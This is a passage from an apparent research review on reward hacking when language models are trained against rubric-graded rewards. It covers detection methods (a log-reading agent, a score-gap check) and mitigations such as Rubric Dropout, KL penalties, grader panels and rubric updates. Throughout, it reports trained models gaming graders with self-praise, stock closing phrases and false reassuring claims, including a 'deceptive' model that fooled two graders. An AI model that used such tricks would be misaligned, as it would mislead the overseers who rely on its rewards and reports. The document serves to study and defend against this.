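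Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with larger models and calculated how much panel reward a developer would lose by stopping at the peak of each signal. The loss was at most 0.13% for $\Delta$ and 0.45–1.81% for the training score.

The method would be misleading if the answers written with the rubric got worse during training, because the model would then be approaching a poor target. The panel found no such decline in either run with the weak grader. In medicine, it scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 out of 1 throughout training, always at least 0.45 higher than the same model's answers without the rubric. Even before training, the model's answers with the rubric met far more of the criteria than its answers without the rubric did at any point in training.

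A serious limitation of the check is that it can't reveal gaps in the rubric. A rising $\Delta$ means that the model is getting closer to meeting the rubric's criteria, even if those criteria are wrong. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b as the grader, $\Delta$ kept improving to the end, yet the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric. The check can still help a developer stop training before grader errors do too much damage.

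### An agent that reads the training log

Researchers can also use CHERRL to test detection methods, because its developers know which trick each model learned and roughly when. Wang and colleagues built an agent, a language model with tools for reading answers from any training step, counting patterns and running calculations. The training log it read contained the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but nothing about the planted bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, hypothesized which trick the model had learned, and then searched for the step where that trick had begun to spread.

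The table compares its estimates with the onset that Wang and colleagues calculated from the hidden bonus. The range covers the onsets they got with different thresholds.

| Planted bias | Calculated onset | Range | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| HealthBench, certain phrases | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
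| VerInstruct, fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

Four of the six estimates fell inside the range, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps early. The errors relative to the calculated onset totaled 120 steps, mostly from the fixed layout, which spread gradually. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had a total error of 198 steps with the same underlying model, and between 269 and 420 steps with three Claude models.

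A simpler monitor, which judged a few answers at a time from 16 steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. A single answer that ends "feel free to ask" looks harmless, so the trick becomes visible only when a growing share of answers end that way.

The agent costs about five cents per log, which is cheap enough for routine use. But its explanations were less reliable than its dates. It attributed the "feel free to ask" habit to answers getting longer, even though it cited the phrase itself as evidence. A person should therefore read the evidence before changing the reward.

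All six models had learned a trick, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a model that hadn't. The agent also read complete logs after training had finished, and the tricks left obvious patterns in the text. Finding a subtle false claim during training would be much harder.

### Slowing the decline

Detection helps a developer decide when to stop training, but some methods are meant to make longer training safer. *Rubric Dropout* adapts a standard technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. At every step, software removes a random share of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. A model that has learned a trick for satisfying one criterion gets no reward from that criterion when it is removed. The grader still judges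 the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra grading calls.

All the answers in a group must share the same criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. Suppose the model writes answer A twice. Both copies warn of kidney harm (5 points) and advise asking a doctor or pharmacist (2), but neither names an alternative (3). If software drops the alternative for one copy and the advice for the other, the first copy scores 7/7 and the second 5/8. GRPO would then treat the first copy as better, even though the text is identical. Software therefore selects one set of criteria for the whole group and selects a new set at the next step.

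#### What dropping criteria changes

Dropping criteria at random doesn't change which answers training favours on average, at least before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It mainly changes how steady the reward is. Let $c_k$ be the number of points by which an answer beats its group's average on criterion $k$. If each criterion has a probability $f$ of being dropped, the answer's total lead has

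$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k c_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k c_k^2$$

With $f = 0.5$, an answer that leads by 10 points on a single criterion has an average lead of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. An answer that leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria has the same average but a standard deviation of 1.6. Broad improvements therefore earn a steadier reward than tricks aimed at one criterion.

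*Rubric Dropout* presents this only as an intuition. That caution is sensible, because random noise tends to average out over a long run. The argument also gives little reason to expect protection against a trick that works on many criteria at once, such as a confident tone.

#### Results

The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600. Over-crediting is the share of criteria that the training grader accepted and the reference grader rejected.

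| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best reference score | Late reference score | Late over-crediting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | about 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | none | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | about 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

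Dropout raised reference scores late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science across models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Most of the gain in the 8-billion-parameter runs came from criteria that required substance, such as a comparison or a limitation. The advantage lasted when the researchers extended these runs to two passes through the data.

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model's reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 with about 30% of criteria dropped, and 16.4 with about 50% dropped. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5% would have been much better than continuing with dropout and ending near 53%. Dropout is most useful when a developer can't tell exactly when to stop.

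The medical gains could also be chance. The 3-point gain came from the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 26.2% with half the criteria dropped and 23.2% without dropout. A second run with the same dropout settings scored 23.1%, no better than without dropout. Nearly all the other settings had only one run. The larger science gains are more convincing, but they need repeating too.

Removing too many criteria is harmful. With about 60% of them removed, the medical score late in training was 0.5 points below the untreated run, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer. A run using POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ, scored 1.2 points below the untreated run, perhaps because POW3R concentrated the reward on the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

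#### Dropping similar criteria together

Long rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, so a trick can keep earning points from one criterion after a similar one is randomly dropped. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops each group as a whole, so the requirement disappears half the time.

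Software forms the groups by comparing the wording of the criteria, which doesn't always work. In one rubric, about a common elbow injury in children, it put two criteria in different groups even though both require the answer to say that the injury is most common between ages 2 and 3.

Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. The largest difference again came from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, where Block Dropout was compared with the weaker of two ordinary-dropout runs. In the earlier pair of runs, it scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout. The method may help, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the six positive results.

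#### Staying close to the starting model

An older method is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which changes the objective to

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[J] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, KL measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that a grader is most reliable on answers like those the model wrote before training.

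Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with their 14-billion-parameter grader that scored without reasoning. The trained model exploited the grader at every strength. Mahmoud and colleagues used a penalty of 0.01 in all their main runs, and it didn't prevent hacking with GPT-4o-mini either.

One reason is that a trick can be closer to the starting model than a real improvement. Suppose again that a reassuring last sentence wrongly adds 0.1 to the reward and that naming paracetamol deservedly adds 0.3. If training optimises the penalised objective perfectly and the two features are independent, it multiplies the odds of each feature by $e^{b/\beta}$, where $b$ is the reward that feature adds.

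| Penalty strength | Answers with the reassuring sentence | Answers naming paracetamol |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 0.1% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 54% | 2% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 76% | 29% |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 98% | over 99% |

Because the penalty restricts good and bad changes alike, making it strong enough to limit reward hacking also blocks most of the improvement, and weakening it allows both. It can still stop a model from drifting into nonsense.

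### Reducing the grader's mistakes

A more accurate grader directly addresses one cause of the decline. Checking a criterion with a program leaves the model being trained much less to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* therefore uses programs where possible and gives the grading model only the material it needs for each remaining criterion. For example, a grader checking whether an answer names a painkiller doesn't need to see a closing paragraph that praises the answer. Deciding which evidence each criterion needs takes extra work, and hiding too much could make a correct verdict impossible.

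A reward can also combine rubric scores with a test of the result. StitchCUDA (Chen et al.) pairs a rubric with rewards from running the code, so code that looks good but doesn't work earns no net reward. An answer about ibuprofen can't be tested this way, because nobody can run it to see whether the patient is harmed.

#### Panels as the reward

A developer can use several graders to supply the reward for open-ended answers. Suppose three graders each wrongly credit 20% of unmet criteria. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote wrongly credits 10.4%, and a rule that requires all three to agree wrongly credits 0.8%. The stricter rule also rejects more good answers. If each grader recognises 90% of met criteria, all three will recognise the same met criterion only 73% of the time.

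Graders often make the same mistakes, so these figures are optimistic. Liu and colleagues' deceptive Llama model fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so a panel of those two would probably have rewarded it too. *Rubric Dropout* cites earlier work in which panels of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

A panel can also combine graders that look for different qualities. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten graders, covering qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and harmlessness. They trained a small model on 2,000 examples to predict an overall preference from the ten scores. The table shows how much of the variation in preferences each method explained.

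| Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Best single grader | 35.3% |
| Average of the ten | 49.8% |
| Learned combination | 57.8% |

The learned combination was also more robust when the researchers distorted some graders' scales, for example by making those graders too generous. This is useful if a prompt change makes one grader more lenient.

This is only indirect evidence about training, because the preferences came from a language model playing 14 characters and the answers were fixed. Harmlessness contributed little to the predictions, perhaps because few of the answers were harmful. An optimiser could therefore get a high reward by producing harmful answers that score well on everything else. Before using a learned panel as a reward, a developer should add bad answers to the panel's training data and check that dangerous ones score low.

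Panels also multiply the number of grading calls, and they can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. A grader that supplies the reward can no longer serve as an independent check. Most developers are probably better off training with one good grader and saving the others for checking.

### Filling gaps in the definition

#### Updating the criteria during training

A developer can revise the rubric as the model's answers change. Suppose the ibuprofen rubric has no penalties and training has made answers like B common. A language model compares B with the safe answer C and adds a penalty of 5 for the false claim to the rubric. This halves B's reward and leaves C's unchanged.

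*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) tested this approach by training Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of prompts, one general and one written for experts. During training, o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers and wrote new criteria from them. On separate prompts with fixed rubrics, the resulting models scored higher than models trained with human-written rubrics alone or with a simple overall score. The test rubrics included none of the new criteria, so the models didn't do better merely because they had trained on them. But the test could still miss any fault that its rubrics left out.

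*DR Tulu* trains a model to research questions on the web and cite its evidence. Its rubric updates target hacking more directly because, as Chen and colleagues explain, the project keeps adding rules against tricks that appear during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) also adapts the rubric to the model's answers, and rewards answers for how much they cover and how well evidence supports them.

Updating the rubric requires extra calls to a language model, and a bad new criterion can introduce another fault. Updating also makes the reward curve hard to interpret, because scores can change when the answers don't, as when B's score halved. A developer therefore needs a fixed test to measure progress, and must use the same version of the rubric for every answer in a group.

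The updates also come late. *RubricArmor* (2026), which searches for loopholes before training, points out that updated rubrics respond only to behaviour the model has already produced. If the model has learned to make a false claim in most of its answers, a new penalty has to undo behaviour that earlier training rewarded. If the model comparing the answers also treats the claim as true, it won't add the penalty.

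#### Penalties for known tricks

A simpler option is to add the same few criteria to every rubric before training. *AdvancedIF* (2025) did this while training a model to follow detailed instructions. Without the extra criteria, the model tended to write answers that were too long or had odd additions that misled the grader, and its answers were less coherent and relevant. This comes from reading examples, so it doesn't show how much the criteria reduced hacking.

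These penalties take little effort to add because developers can reuse them, but they cover only known tricks. They are also less effective if points for other criteria can make up for the loss. An all-or-nothing reward prevents this by giving credit only if an answer meets every criterion, so an answer that uses a known trick gets no credit. *AdvancedIF* compared this reward with the usual one, which is the share of criteria met. The all-or-nothing reward averaged 58.1% on the paper's benchmark and the usual one 53.6%, although the usual one did better on one of the three parts. The experiment didn't test the penalties separately.

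A penalty also works only if the grader detects the trick. Liu and colleagues told their graders to treat any answer designed to win a high score as very poor. In the case of the missing essay, gpt-oss-120b checked the answer for this and found no attempt to game the score.
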